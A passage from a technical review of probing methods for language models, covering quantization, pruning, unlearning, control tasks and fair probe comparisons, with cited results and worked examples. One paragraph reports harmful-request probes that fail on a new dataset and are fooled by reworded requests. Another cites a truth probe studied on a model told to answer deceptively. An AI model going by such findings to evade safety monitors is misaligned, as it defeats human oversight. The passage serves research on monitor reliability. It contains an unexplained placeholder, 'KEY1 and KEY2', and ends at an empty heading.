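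A model can lose many facts even when average losses are small. In *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse*, Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026) asked four models to complete statements such as "The capital of [country] is". With a different four-bit method, Llama-3.1-8B lost 2,116 of the 7,777 facts it had originally recalled, or 27 percent, while the other three models lost about 12 percent. At two bits, all four failed almost completely.

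Applying the logit lens at every layer showed what had happened inside the models. When the four-bit Llama model gave a wrong answer, the right token still gained probability in the middle and late layers, but less than in the original model, and another token overtook it. In the two-bit model, the right token's probability stayed near zero at every layer, and it ranked in the tens of thousands. That model output mostly common words such as "the".

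As in earlier logit lens experiments, this failure doesn't show that the information is absent from the activations. Three other results make real damage to the representations more likely:

- Centered kernel alignment, which ignores rotations, found almost no similarity between the two-bit and original activations.
- Copying correct activations for the subject of a sentence into the two-bit model didn't restore the answer, although it often did in the four-bit model.
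- Two-bit rounding of a few early layers was enough to cause the failure, even when Zhou and colleagues left all later layers and the head unchanged.

The table gives the last result for Llama-3.1-8B, on facts that both the original and the four-bit model recalled.

| Layers rounded to two bits | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 100.00 |
| First layer | 65.47 |
| First two | 41.65 |
| First three | 24.66 |
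| First four | 10.72 |
| First six | 2.51 |

A damaged head can't explain the failure here, because the head is the original one. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the early layers destroy the signal irreversibly. But the later layers learned to work with the original activations, so they might also fail if the information is still present in a different form. Refitting a probe after the rounded layers would distinguish these cases. The closest result with a trained probe comes from the three-value Qwen model of Malik and colleagues, described earlier, whose last-layer probe fell almost to chance. That result is for another model and task, but it also points to damaged representations at very low precision.

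Zhou and colleagues repaired much of the four-bit damage without training. They tested each four-bit model on the facts it had lost, so accuracy started at zero. Keeping the first two layers of Llama-3.1-8B at eight bits raised accuracy to 67.91 percent. Strengthening the scores from the layer where the model was most confident raised it further, to 75.19 percent. In Qwen3-8B, with a slightly different first step, the figures were 40.24 and 79.88 percent.

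The first step adds bits, which prevents some of the damage, so its success doesn't show that the information survived in the four-bit model. The second step uses scores from a layer inside the model, so its success is better evidence that the answer was available and late layers obscured it. Some of the recovery was probably due to chance. The test included only facts that the four-bit model got wrong, perhaps many of them by a small margin, so almost any change to the model would have corrected a few. Testing a random change of similar size would show how many.

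### Pruning

Pruning can leave the right answer just below the top of a model's ranking. In *The Benchmark Illusion*, Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) deleted half the weights of Qwen3-8B with WANDA, which selects weights by their size and by the activations that pass through them. They tested the pruned model on TyDiQA, a set of questions in several languages. For each question, the model generated a free-form answer and also chose among four options, based on the probability it gave each option's text. The study used no probes and didn't examine hidden states.

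Wen and colleagues tracked questions that the original model had answered correctly both by choosing from options and by writing the answer. After pruning, the model could still choose the right option but could no longer write the answer for 12 percent of these questions in English, 39 percent in Swahili and 50 percent in Bengali. It failed few questions in both formats. When it failed only in writing, the first token of the right answer had a median rank of 3.5 out of a vocabulary of 151,936. For questions that the original model had already failed, the median rank after pruning was 17.

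Random sampling often recovered the demoted answers. Pruning lowered the accuracy of the model's most likely answer from 46.9 to 37.8 percent, but the share of questions with at least one right answer among ten samples fell only from 57.0 to 56.3 percent. So the model probably didn't completely lose the ability to answer most of the affected questions.

The experiment provides less evidence about stored knowledge, because each prompt included a passage where the model could find the answer even if pruning had erased the fact from its weights. The passage also makes the multiple-choice test easier. The wrong options are answers to other questions, so they usually don't appear in the passage, and a model could often succeed by choosing the one option that does. Wen and colleagues also tried wrong options spelled similarly to the right one, and the results barely changed, but a model could still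 use this shortcut with those options.

Part of the drop may come from how the answers were scored. In the paper's main example, the original model gave "Around 1427" as the date the Azores were discovered, and the pruned model gave "the 15th century". The second answer is vaguer but not false, yet the scoring rule counted it as an error. With one worked example added to the prompt, the loss from pruning fell from 23.5 to 5.5 points in Swahili and from 12.5 to 1.0 in Arabic. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the example may have helped by showing the model what kind of answer to give.

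The pattern also depends on the model. Mistral-7B and Phi-3-mini showed it even more strongly than Qwen3-8B, but among Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, only the two largest clearly lost more in written answers than in multiple choice. The smaller ones lost at least as much in multiple choice. Wen and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that large models may store the same information in several places, so that deleting half the weights leaves some of it intact.

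### Output or representation?

The interventions differ both in where most of the damage appears and in how directly anyone has measured it.

| Intervention | Where most of the damage appears | Trained probe or decoder? |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearning | Output | Yes, at several layers |
| Refusal training | Output | Yes, at the best layer |
| Instruction tuning | Both, depending on the model | Yes, at the best layer |
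| Four-bit quantization | Output, with weaker internal signals | No |
| Two-bit quantization | Representations, from the early layers on | No |
| Three-value weights | Representations | Yes, at the last layer |
| Pruning half the weights | Output in larger models, both in smaller ones | No |

Training objectives explain part of this pattern. Many unlearning methods and refusal training reward a change in what the model writes, which the model can achieve without losing the underlying information. RMU changes hidden states directly, but only at chosen layers, and it doesn't specifically target what a new decoder could read. Quantization and pruning don't target particular behavior or knowledge. They disturb weights throughout the model, so the result depends mainly on how large the disturbance is and how much of it the model can tolerate.

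"Output" in the table doesn't always mean a fault in the output head. Chen and colleagues left the head unchanged, and the four-bit errors reached it through slightly altered activations. When the right token falls from first place to third, the activations still place it above all but two tokens in the vocabulary. A new head might restore the order, or the activations might have become too noisy to separate the leading candidates. We can't tell which from token ranks alone, and measuring how much accuracy a new head could regain would require refitting a probe on the same items.

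A stronger intervention can turn one kind of damage into the other. Quantization to four bits weakened the signal, while quantization to two bits prevented it from appearing at all. Longer fine-tuning can have a similar effect, as in the grammar experiments of Luo and colleagues. Model size also matters. The same pruning that mostly lowered the rank of answers in Qwen3-8B also damaged recognition in smaller models in the same family.

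## What does a high or a low probe accuracy establish?

A high probe accuracy establishes that a linear classifier, trained on enough labelled examples, can predict the label from the activations of new items of the same kind. It does not establish that the model uses the information, that it learned the information from the material in question, or that it could give the answer if asked in the right way.

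A high probe accuracy applies only to items like those the probe was fitted on. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on language models' last-layer activations to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Accuracy was above 98 percent on held-out requests from the same datasets, but at most 30.5 percent on harmful requests from another dataset, HarmBench. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes on the original datasets. The researchers then replaced the harmful part of each request with something innocent and kept the rest, for example changing a question about making a bomb to one about making bread. The probes classified only 8 to 37 percent of these harmless versions as harmless, because they had mostly learned the phrasing that went with harmful requests.

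### When the probe does the learning

A probe with enough weights can fit labels that have nothing to do with the activations. Take n activation vectors in d dimensions and give each a random label y of +1 or −1. A linear probe fits them all if it has weights w and a bias b for which

w·h_i + b = y_i for every item i

This is a system of n equations with d + 1 unknowns. The points are in *general position* if no three lie on a line, no four lie in a plane, and so on. If they are, and n is at most d + 1, the equations are independent and have a solution for any set of labels. With 500 examples and 4,096 activations, a linear probe can therefore fit any of the 2⁵⁰⁰ possible labellings, so a training accuracy of 100 percent is not evidence that the activations encode the labels. Even when n is 2(d + 1), or 8,194 examples here, half of all labellings are linearly separable.

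Held-out accuracy rules out memorization only if the test items share nothing with the training items that the probe could memorize. When the task is to label each word in a sentence with its part of speech, most words in the test sentences also occur in the training sentences. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how much a probe can gain from memorizing words. Their *control task* randomly assigns each distinct word one of 45 tags, which stays the same wherever the word occurs. A probe can learn this task only by recognizing words and memorizing their tags. *Selectivity* is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

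The table shows their results, in percent, for the first layer of ELMo, an early language model.

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, weight matrix limited to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The larger nonlinear probe beat the linear one by 0.1 points on real tags and by 21.6 on random ones, so its high accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. A linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first, at 96.6 percent, but its selectivity was higher there, at 31.4. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe may be more accurate on the first layer because word identity is easier to read there.

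A useful control task lets the probe use the same shortcut as the real task. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether copying a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will recover a correct answer. Copying works more often with states from early in the reasoning, so a probe could do well using position alone. One control therefore shuffles the labels only among states at the same position. The real probes' AUROC exceeded the control's by an average of 0.284 for a Llama model and 0.263 for a Qwen model, so they used information beyond position.

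### Should a probe be allowed to learn?

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object to limiting the probe at all. They take the purpose of probing to be estimating the mutual information between the label T and the activations R. Any probe q gives a lower bound on it:

I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T | R)

H(T) is the entropy of the labels and H_q(T | R) is the probe's average cross-entropy loss. A probe with a lower loss gives a tighter bound. By this argument, researchers should always use the best probe they can find, and there is no difference between learning the task and finding the information in the activations.

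Pimentel and colleagues also point out that if no two sentences produce the same activations, the activations determine the sentence, so they contain exactly as much information about the label as the sentence does. The same would be true of a network with random weights, and of most networks after fine-tuning or quantization. If damage meant losing this information, almost no intervention would damage a representation, so a test for damage has to limit what the probe can compute.

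The objection holds for one use of the test, which is to find out whether a new head could restore accuracy. The probe is then that new head, and it should learn as much as it can from its labels. Selectivity matters when the claim is about what the network itself has learned.

Even then, selectivity is an imperfect measure. Belinkov notes that control tasks suit properties of single words and that it is less clear how to build them for whole sentences. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that control accuracy depends only on the probe. It also depends on the activations. If word identity is hard to recover from a layer, every probe on that layer will do badly on the control task and so look selective. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes instead measuring how many bits it takes to send the labels to someone who has the activations,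 which counts the probe's complexity as well as its errors.

### Does the model use the information?

High probe accuracy doesn't by itself show that a model uses the information the probe reads. A diagnosis of output damage already implies that the model is making poor use of information a probe can read. The model may encode the information only as a by-product. Belinkov describes an experiment with Ravichander and Hovy in which they trained models on data where every example had the same value of some property. This made the property useless for the task, but probes could still learn to predict it from the models' activations.

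High accuracy also doesn't show where a model uses the information a probe detects. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), a probe distinguished two tasks perfectly at all 32 layers of the model Chameleon-7B because the tasks use different vocabulary, but interventions had their effect mainly around layer 5.

Sometimes the model does use the information, but not along the probe's direction. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) trained regression probes to predict people's birth years from the activations of Llama-2-7B. To test a direction, they replaced the component of one person's activations along that direction with another person's, then checked whether the model's predicted decade moved to the second person's. They compared an ordinary least-squares probe, a *ridge* probe (which penalizes large weights), and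 a direction trained to make the replacement work.

| Direction | Error in predicting birth year | Error in predicted decade after replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.067 | 13.7 |
| Ridge | 0.251 | 7.1 |
| Trained on the effect of the replacement | 0.689 | 6.4 |

The error was also 13.7 with no replacement at all, so the direction that predicted best had no effect on the model. Emneby and colleagues explain this with the formula for the weight that a ridge probe gives to a principal direction v of the activations:

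weight = cov(v, target) / (var(v) + λ/n)

Here λ is the strength of the penalty and n is the number of examples. Least squares is the case λ = 0. If the activations barely vary along v, dividing by the tiny variance turns even a chance covariance into a large weight. The probe then relies on directions that the model does not use.

Testing on new people would have raised suspicion about the least-squares probe here, because its error rose from 0.05 to 0.38 while the ridge probe's stayed near 0.28. Testing on held-out data would not have helped with the second network, a small transformer trained on artificial sequences. The least-squares probe's error on that data was about a tenth of the ridge probe's, even though steering along the least-squares probe's directions did almost nothing.

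Emneby and colleagues chose the ridge penalty that worked best in the interventions, so the ridge probe's success is partly due to selection. Their theory covers only regression, not the classifiers normally used as probes. Their results are still a reason to be careful when interpreting failed interventions. Someone who tested only the least-squares direction might have concluded that Llama-2-7B doesn't use its representation of birth years, but intervening on another direction shows that it does.

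Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, found a similar mismatch in multilingual BERT. They compared three rankings of neurons, two based on probes and one based only on the differences between class averages. The last wasn't the best ranking for prediction, but it was better than the others at picking out neurons that the model used.

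A feature's importance to the probe can differ from its importance to the model's answer, but it is less certain by how much. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B while the model was instructed to answer deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations into features, then ranked the features by their alignment with the probe and by how sensitive the model's true-or-false answer was to them. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings. Removing features that ranked high in both changed up to 27 percent of the answers, compared with 6 percent for features that ranked high only in alignment with the probe and 1 percent for random ones.

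On held-out data the contrast was smaller, at 12.2 percent for the shared features, 8.5 percent for those only the probe favored, and 1.0 percent for random ones. Some difference between the first two groups is also expected, because the researchers had selected the shared features for their influence on the answer. The features only the probe favored still mattered far more than random ones, so the probe was a rough guide to what the model used.

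### Where did the information come from?

Probe accuracy can be high in a network that has learned nothing. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) reports probes on a network trained to design molecules. Probes predicting how drug-like a molecule is scored 0.586 on the trained network and 0.581 on an untrained copy with random weights. The trained network's advantage was at most 0.036 on any property. Only the trained network could generate good molecules, so the probe scores did not reflect what training had achieved.

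Random weights scramble the input but don't necessarily erase it, and a probe can often learn to read the scrambled version. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) therefore proposes testing a probe's score against the scores of probes on B random copies of the network:

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

With 100 copies, the smallest possible p is about 0.01. In one experiment, probes predicted whether a film review was positive from each layer of BERT. The probes clearly beat guessing at every layer, but at no layer did they do significantly better than probes on the random copies. When the task was predicting parts of speech, they did significantly better only at the middle layers. The other layers still contain part-of-speech information, since much of it is available from the identity of the word. The sentiment result doesn't prove that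 training added nothing, because the advantage over the random copies grew in the later layers and the experiment used only 1,000 sentences.

Comparing a trained network with a random one can show whether training mattered at all, but not which part of the training data mattered. That requires a reference model, such as the retrained networks in the class-unlearning experiments. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) also uses intermediate baselines, which are networks that keep one property of the trained weights and randomize everything else.

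### Could the model express it?

A probe learns what the labels mean from thousands of examples, whereas the model has to work it out from the prompt. In *Decodable but Not Actionable*, Liang, Cheng and Wajid (2026) measured how much this can matter. They gave eight language models technical drawings as text, with the type and coordinates of each element, and asked which of eight relations, such as parallel, tangent or no constraint, held between two elements. They scored the answers by *macro-F1*, which averages a combined measure of precision and recall over the eight relations. Guessing scores 0.125.

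Probes scored between 0.683 and 0.725, while the models' own answers scored between 0.028 and 0.344. Mistral-7B answered "coincident" for 99.8 percent of the pairs. Correcting for this kind of bias raised the models' scores only to between 0.142 and 0.380.

The researchers then fine-tuned three of the models on 400 labelled pairs.

| | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, random weights | 0.475 | 0.531 | 0.509 |
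| Probe, trained weights | 0.694 | 0.717 | 0.720 |
| Probe, trained weights, 400 labels | 0.611 | 0.627 | 0.624 |
| Model's own answers | 0.089 | 0.141 | 0.129 |
| Model's own answers after fine-tuning on 400 labels | 0.637 | 0.680 | 0.699 |

After fine-tuning on the same 400 labels, the models' answers were slightly better than the probes' predictions, so much of the original gap may have come from the labels that only the probes had received. Liang and colleagues point out that fine-tuning can also change the representations, so its success doesn't prove that they already contained the answer and the models failed to output it.

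The gap is also not evidence of a faulty output head, because the probes use activations taken at the two elements from a layer 44 to 72 percent of the way through the model.

Probes on untrained, random-weight networks reached more than half the score of probes on trained ones. For a different label, whether a whole drawing had too few constraints, too many or the right number, probes scored 0.676 to 0.690 on random networks and 0.718 to 0.739 on trained ones. Liang and colleagues' other control, which shuffled the labels across all items, was less informative. They reported selectivities of 0.558 to 0.597, which implies that the control probes scored about 0.12. That is the same as guessing, so subtracting their score only repeats the comparison with chance.

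A decodable label may also contain too little information to produce the right answer. Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, studied Llama-3.1-8B's wrong answers to medical exam questions, including questions that the model answered correctly in most of its attempts. A probe found a weak signal distinguishing wrong answers on those questions from other wrong answers. Its accuracy was 71.6 percent, compared with 66.7 percent for always choosing the more common kind. The paper's abstract calls the 71.6 percent balanced accuracy, but the text gives balanced accuracy as 62.3 percent.

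Liu tried to correct the errors by adding fixed vectors to the activations, but none of the 29 configurations reliably raised accuracy on 1,273 test questions. Removing the direction associated with these errors lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, while removing random directions changed it by 0.3 points on average, so the model's accuracy did depend on that direction.

Correction might fail even with a perfect probe, because the label marks a wrong answer to a question the model usually gets right, but doesn't identify the right option. A vector that is the same for every question can't identify it either. A small nonlinear network, which could adjust the activations differently for each question, gained 2.8 points.

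### What low accuracy leaves open

A probe may score near chance because the information is gone, because the probe was poorly trained, or because it read the activations at the wrong position. Liu's probe, for example, scored 54.4 percent at the end of the question, where chance was 50 percent, but did better at the end of the answer. The information may also be present at the right position in a form that no linear classifier can read.

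The standard example is *XOR*, where the label depends on whether two values agree. Suppose a network represents animals with two numbers, each 1 or −1, and an intervention replaces the first number with the product of the two.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Cat 1 | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Cat 2 | (1, −1) | (−1, −1) |
| Dog 1 | (−1, 1) | (−1, 1) |
| Dog 2 | (−1, −1) | (1, −1) |

Before the intervention, the first number alone identifies the cats. Afterwards, the two numbers match for cats and differ for dogs. No linear score w·h + b can then be positive for both cats and negative for both dogs. The two cats' activations cancel out, so their scores add up to 2b, and the same is true of the two dogs. The cats' sum would have to be positive and the dogs' sum negative, which is impossible because the sums are equal.

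A probe trained with cross-entropy loss does no better than guessing here. Both classes have the same average activation vector, (0, 0), so the probe reaches the lowest loss by ignoring the activations. Mean projection and LEACE are designed to make the class averages equal in this way. A line chosen by hand can classify three of the four animals correctly, but training doesn't find it because its error on the fourth would raise the loss too much.

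The intervention loses no information, however, because applying it a second time restores the original activations exactly. Multiplying the two numbers still gives the label, 1 for every cat and −1 for every dog. A probe with two hidden ReLU units can also recover the label by computing |h₁ + h₂|, which is 2 for cats and 0 for dogs. The four-number test would still classify this intervention as representation damage, because refit probe accuracy falls from 100 percent to chance.

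The same can happen with real data. When Liang and colleagues trained classifiers directly on the coordinates in the drawings, a linear classifier scored 0.372 and a nonlinear one based on decision trees scored 0.697. In Liu's experiments, by contrast, nonlinear probes did little or no better than linear ones, so the linear probes that found only a weak signal probably weren't missing a strong nonlinear one.

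### Information relative to a reader

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give a definition of information that depends on who is reading it. They start with a *predictive family* V, the set of predictors that the reader can use. The uncertainty about a label Y that remains after seeing X is the lowest average loss that any predictor in the family can achieve:

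H_V(Y | X) = inf over f in V of E[−log f[X](Y)]

H_V(Y | ∅) is the same quantity for predictors that see nothing. The *usable information* from X to Y is the difference:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

If V contains every possible function, this is ordinary mutual information, which Pimentel and colleagues want to estimate. If V contains only linear classifiers with a softmax, it is the information a linear probe could use with unlimited data.

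In the animal example, the label has one bit of entropy. A linear probe can use all of it before the intervention and none of it afterwards, while a probe that can multiply the two numbers can use the full bit both times. Computing |h₁ + h₂| in a further layer would make the full bit available to a linear probe again. Xu and colleagues illustrate the same effect with an encrypted message, which contains all the information in the original, though a reader without the computing power to decrypt it can't use any of it. Usable information can therefore increase from one layer to the next, which is why probes can improve with depth.

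Under this definition, a fall in refit probe accuracy is evidence that an intervention has reduced the linearly usable information at one layer. Researchers can check this claim because they can estimate usable information from samples. Xu and colleagues prove that the estimate is close to the true value if the predictive family isn't too complex, and the error typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of samples. By contrast, mutual information between a label and thousands of activations is hard to estimate.

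### Evidence for the stronger claims

Each stronger claim needs its own experiment in addition to the probe.

| Claim | Further evidence | Control |
|---|---|---|
| The model uses the information. | Changing the information in the activations changes the model's answers in the predicted way. | Changes of the same size in random directions |
| The model learned it from particular material. | Probe accuracy is higher than in a reference model that never saw the material. | The same probe training for both models |
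| The model could express it. | The model answers correctly after a better prompt or brief fine-tuning. | A reference model with the same prompt or fine-tuning |
| The information is gone. | Nonlinear probes also fail, at other layers and tokens too, and relearning is as slow as in a reference model. | The same nonlinear probes on the original model, to show that they can succeed |

Absence of information is the hardest thing to establish with a probe. Under the bound from Pimentel and colleagues, a successful probe can prove that information is present, but a failed one can't prove that it is missing, because a stronger probe might still find it. Stronger probes can also succeed by computing the label from whatever traces of the input remain, as the decision trees did with raw coordinates. If a nonlinear probe succeeds after unlearning, researchers should also run it on the reference model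 before treating the result as evidence of surviving memory.

Relearning can test whether information is absent. It doesn't require choosing a probe, and it can use information in any layer. But it measures how quickly one training procedure recovers an ability, so it can miss information that the procedure doesn't use. We can be certain that information is absent only when the intervention guarantees it, as when averaging gave the cat and the dog identical activations.

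## How can probe results be compared fairly across conditions?

Two probe scores can differ because researchers trained the probes, prepared their inputs or scored them differently, and this difference can be as large as the effects the researchers are looking for.

### Two scores for the same reference

Two of the papers on class unlearning report different probe accuracies for the same reference model, a ResNet-18 retrained without one CIFAR-10 class. Gao and colleagues report that the probe classified 77.35 percent of the missing class correctly, compared with 45.14 percent in *Erased, but Not Gone* by Yong and colleagues. This 32-point gap is larger than the effect of most of the unlearning methods in either paper.

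The choice of reference can reverse a conclusion. SCRUB in the first paper and Amnesiac in the second both scored about 75 percent, which is slightly below the first paper's reference but almost 30 points above the second's.

| | Gao and colleagues | Yong and colleagues | Likely effect on the second score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing class | Average over all ten | Airplane | Unclear, but at most 14 points |
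| Network's starting weights | Random | Pretrained on CIFAR-100 | Higher |
| Network's training | Up to 300 passes at learning rate 0.05, or 200 at 0.01 (the paper gives both) | 50 passes at 0.01 | Unclear |
| Probe's training | Not stated | Stochastic gradient descent, 10 passes at 0.001 | Possibly much lower |
| Images scored | Test images | Apparently the probe's own training images | Slightly higher, if anything |

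The last row is inferred from the scores, because Yong and colleagues don't say which images they used for scoring. A CIFAR-10 class has 5,000 training images and 1,000 test images, so each correct answer adds 0.02 percentage points on the training set and 0.1 on the test set. All nine of their probe scores for the missing class are multiples of 0.02, but eight are not multiples of 0.1, which points to the training set. Scoring a probe on images it has already seen can't explain a lower result. It probably helps explain why their probe scored 98.26 percent on the retained classes, compared with 90.49 in the other paper, since the network had also trained on those images.

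The choice of class explains less than half of the gap. Gao and colleagues' scores have a standard deviation of 4.55 points across the ten classes. No number in a set of ten can be more than three standard deviations from the set's average, so their airplane score must have been at least 63.7 percent. Pretraining on CIFAR-100 should have made airplanes easier to recognize, because the network learned features from a hundred other classes.

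The most likely main cause is therefore how the probe was trained. The network groups images of the retained classes into separate clusters, so a probe can learn those classes quickly. The missing class has no such cluster, and ten passes at a low learning rate may be too few for the probe to learn the weaker differences that distinguish it. On the original network, the same probe was 0.45 points behind the network's own head on the airplane class and 0.24 points behind on the others, which also suggests too little training.

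We can't settle the question from these papers, because Gao and colleagues don't give their probe's optimizer, number of passes or learning rate, and the networks were also trained differently. Fitting probes to both papers' networks with the same settings would show how much of the gap comes from the probes. In any new comparison, researchers can train each probe until its accuracy on validation items stops improving, and report the accuracy curve. Giving both probes the same number of passes isn't enough, because one set of activations may take longer to learn from.

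### Activation scale

An intervention can make a probe harder to train just by shrinking the activations. Most probes use an *L2 penalty*, which discourages large weights. Such a probe minimizes

Σ loss(w·h_i + b, y_i) + (λ/2)‖w‖²

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose an intervention divides every activation by ten. To give the same scores as before, the probe needs weights ten times larger, and its penalty becomes

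(λ/2)‖10w‖² = (100λ/2)‖w‖²

Multiplying the activations by s has the same effect on the probe's predictions as dividing the penalty by s². For example, if the activations shrink to a tenth of their original size, fitting the probe to them with penalty λ gives the same predictions as fitting it to the original activations with penalty 100λ.

A small example shows how shrinking activations can lower a penalized probe's accuracy. Ten items of a rare class have the activation 1, and 90 items of a common class have the activation −1. The rare class makes up a tenth of the data, as a forgotten CIFAR-10 class does in the probe's data. With λ = 1 and no penalty on the bias, a logistic regression probe gives each rare item an 85 percent probability of belonging to the rare class and classifies all 100 items correctly. If the activations shrink to 0.1 and −0.1, a new probe with the same penalty lowers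 that probability to 13 percent and assigns every item to the common class, although a threshold at zero still separates the classes perfectly.

The same problem can arise when researchers compare layers or token positions. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) studied a language model that follows a group conversation and decides whether to speak or stay silent. They trained logistic regression probes at many layers, both before and after the model's written reasoning. They used C = 0.1 throughout and don't mention standardizing the activations. C is the inverse of λ, so without standardization, C = 0.1 would have acted like C = 0.001 wherever the activations were ten times smaller.

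Removing the penalty doesn't solve the problem if training stops after a fixed number of passes. In plain gradient descent, dividing the activations by ten makes the gradient ten times smaller and gives each change in the weights a tenth of the effect on the score. Together, these act like a learning rate a hundred times lower. The optimizer Adam corrects for the size of the gradient, so with Adam the effect is like a learning rate only ten times lower. Lu and colleagues used Adam for a fixed 100 passes on unnormalized activations, so a difference in scale between their base and tuned models could have affected the comparison.

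Standardizing each model's activations with means and standard deviations from its own fitting set removes a uniform change of scale. Researchers should then tune the probe's regularization penalty separately for each model, using the same candidate values, validation items and selection rule. Tuning still matters after standardization because the classes may differ along a combination of coordinates that varies very little, even when each coordinate varies a normal amount. Coordinates that an intervention has reduced almost to zero also need care, because dividing by their tiny standard deviations magnifies noise.

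### Different chance levels

A probe that chooses among four options gets 25 percent right by guessing, while a model that has to write the answer gets almost nothing right by guessing. The readout gap is therefore about 25 points even when neither has any information about the answer.

This also distorts the split between representation damage and output damage. Suppose an intervention reduces the share of facts available in the activations from 80 to 20 percent. The model and the probe both answer correctly whenever the fact is available, but the probe guesses on the rest.

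| | Before (%) | After (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Available facts | 80 | 20 | −60 |
| Written answers | 80 | 20 | −60 |
| Four-way probe | 85 | 40 | −45 |
| Readout gap | 5 | 20 | +15 |

All the damage is to the representations, but the usual calculation attributes a quarter of it to the output.

If k is the share of items that a probe or model knows and c is its chance of guessing the others, its accuracy is a = k + (1 − k)c. Solving for k gives the corrected score

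k = (a − c)/(1 − c)

The probe's corrected score is (0.85 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.80 before the intervention and (0.40 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.20 after it. Both match the scores of the written answers.

The formula assumes that a probe picks evenly among the options when it can't detect the answer, but the real floor may be higher than 1 divided by the number of options. Mendi and Bent trained a probe to tell which of five reasons to speak, such as a factual error, was present in a conversation. Picking evenly would score 0.20, but probes trained on shuffled labels scored about 0.29. The probe trained on the correct labels scored 0.506 before the model's reasoning and 0.335 after it. With a floor of 0.20, the corrected score falls from 0.38 to 0.17, so almost half of the signal remains. With a floor of 0.29, it falls from 0.30 to 0.06, so only about a fifth remains.

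Unequal class sizes also raise the accuracy that an uninformative probe can reach. The assistant should speak at only about 13 percent of the moments in the dataset, so a probe that always predicts silence is about 87 percent accurate. Mendi and Bent therefore relied on AUROC for this label, because such a probe has an AUROC of 0.5 whatever the class sizes.

Giving the probe and the model the same choice, as Lu and colleagues did with a choice between two nouns, is better than giving them different choices and correcting for the difference. The order of the options should vary, because a model that favors one position can score below chance.

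### Text the model wrote itself

A language model's activations depend on all the text before them. If the original and the changed model each write their own reasoning, probes at the end of that reasoning read activations from different texts. A lower probe score for the changed model may mean that it represents the label less clearly, or only that it wrote less about the label.

In the conversation study, a probe for the model's decision to speak had an AUROC of 0.664 before the reasoning, compared with 0.631 for a classifier that saw only the words of the conversation. After the reasoning, the probe's AUROC was 0.976. It had stayed between 0.64 and 0.68 through three quarters of the reasoning and rose only near the end, where the text may state the conclusion. Mendi and Bent compared the final score with the conversation-only classifier. Training a text classifier on the reasoning as well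 would show how much of the rise comes from the words.

Another of their tests indicates that text can strongly affect probe results. In 89 cases, the model's written reason for its decision differed from the reason in the dataset. Before the reasoning, the probe's prediction matched the written reason in 25.8 percent of these cases and the dataset's reason in 34.8 percent. At the end of the reasoning, the figures were 40.4 and 20.2 percent. The later probe may therefore have been detecting what the model had just written.

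The simplest solution is to run both models on the same fixed text. If the models' own writing matters to the question, the experimenter can also run each model on the other's text. This invented example gives probe accuracy in percent, with a separate probe for each combination of model and text.

| | Text by the original model | Text by the changed model |
|---|---|---|
| Read by the original model | 90 | 72 |
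| Read by the changed model | 88 | 70 |

When each model processes its own text, probe accuracy appears to fall by 20 points, from 90 to 70. When both models process the same text, accuracy differs by only two points whichever of the two texts is used, so the other 18 points come from the difference in text.

Differences in where the items come from can also inflate a probe's score. In Mendi and Bent's data, many of the moments for silence came from ordinary background dialogue, while the moments for speaking came from specially written scenarios, so a probe could score well by recognizing the kind of conversation. When the researchers compared only similar scenarios, the probe's AUROC before the reasoning fell close to the text classifier's. A probe trained on three-line versions of the conversations also scored near chance on full ones, so the items used to fit and test a probe should have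 the same format.

### Items chosen by their outcome

When researchers test a probe only on questions the model got wrong, as in the experiment with KEY1 and KEY2, any right answer from the probe looks like a recovery. Suppose the head and the probe are each right on 80 percent of 1,000 items, and their errors are unrelated.

| | Probe right | Probe wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Head right | 640 | 160 |
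| Head wrong | 160 | 40 |

The probe and the head each make 200 errors, so they are equally accurate and the readout gap is zero. Each gets 160 of the other's errors right. Counting only the head's errors would make the probe seem to recover 80 percent of the missing knowledge.

Comparing a probe's accuracy on the questions a model gets wrong before and after an intervention is unreliable, because the set of wrong questions changes. A model may at first fail only on the 100 hardest of 1,000 questions, and a probe may get 30 percent of those right. After the intervention, the model also fails on 500 easier questions. If the new probe gets 90 percent of the easier questions right and still 30 percent of the hard ones, accuracy on wrong questions rises from 30 to 80 percent. This can happen even if the new probe is less accurate than the old one across all 1,000 questions.

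Keeping only the items that the original model got right causes a different problem. The original model's accuracy is then 100 percent by construction, so the changed model can only match it or do worse, and items that only the changed model gets right don't count. Researchers can avoid both problems by training and testing on all items and reporting the four counts in the table.

### Ceilings

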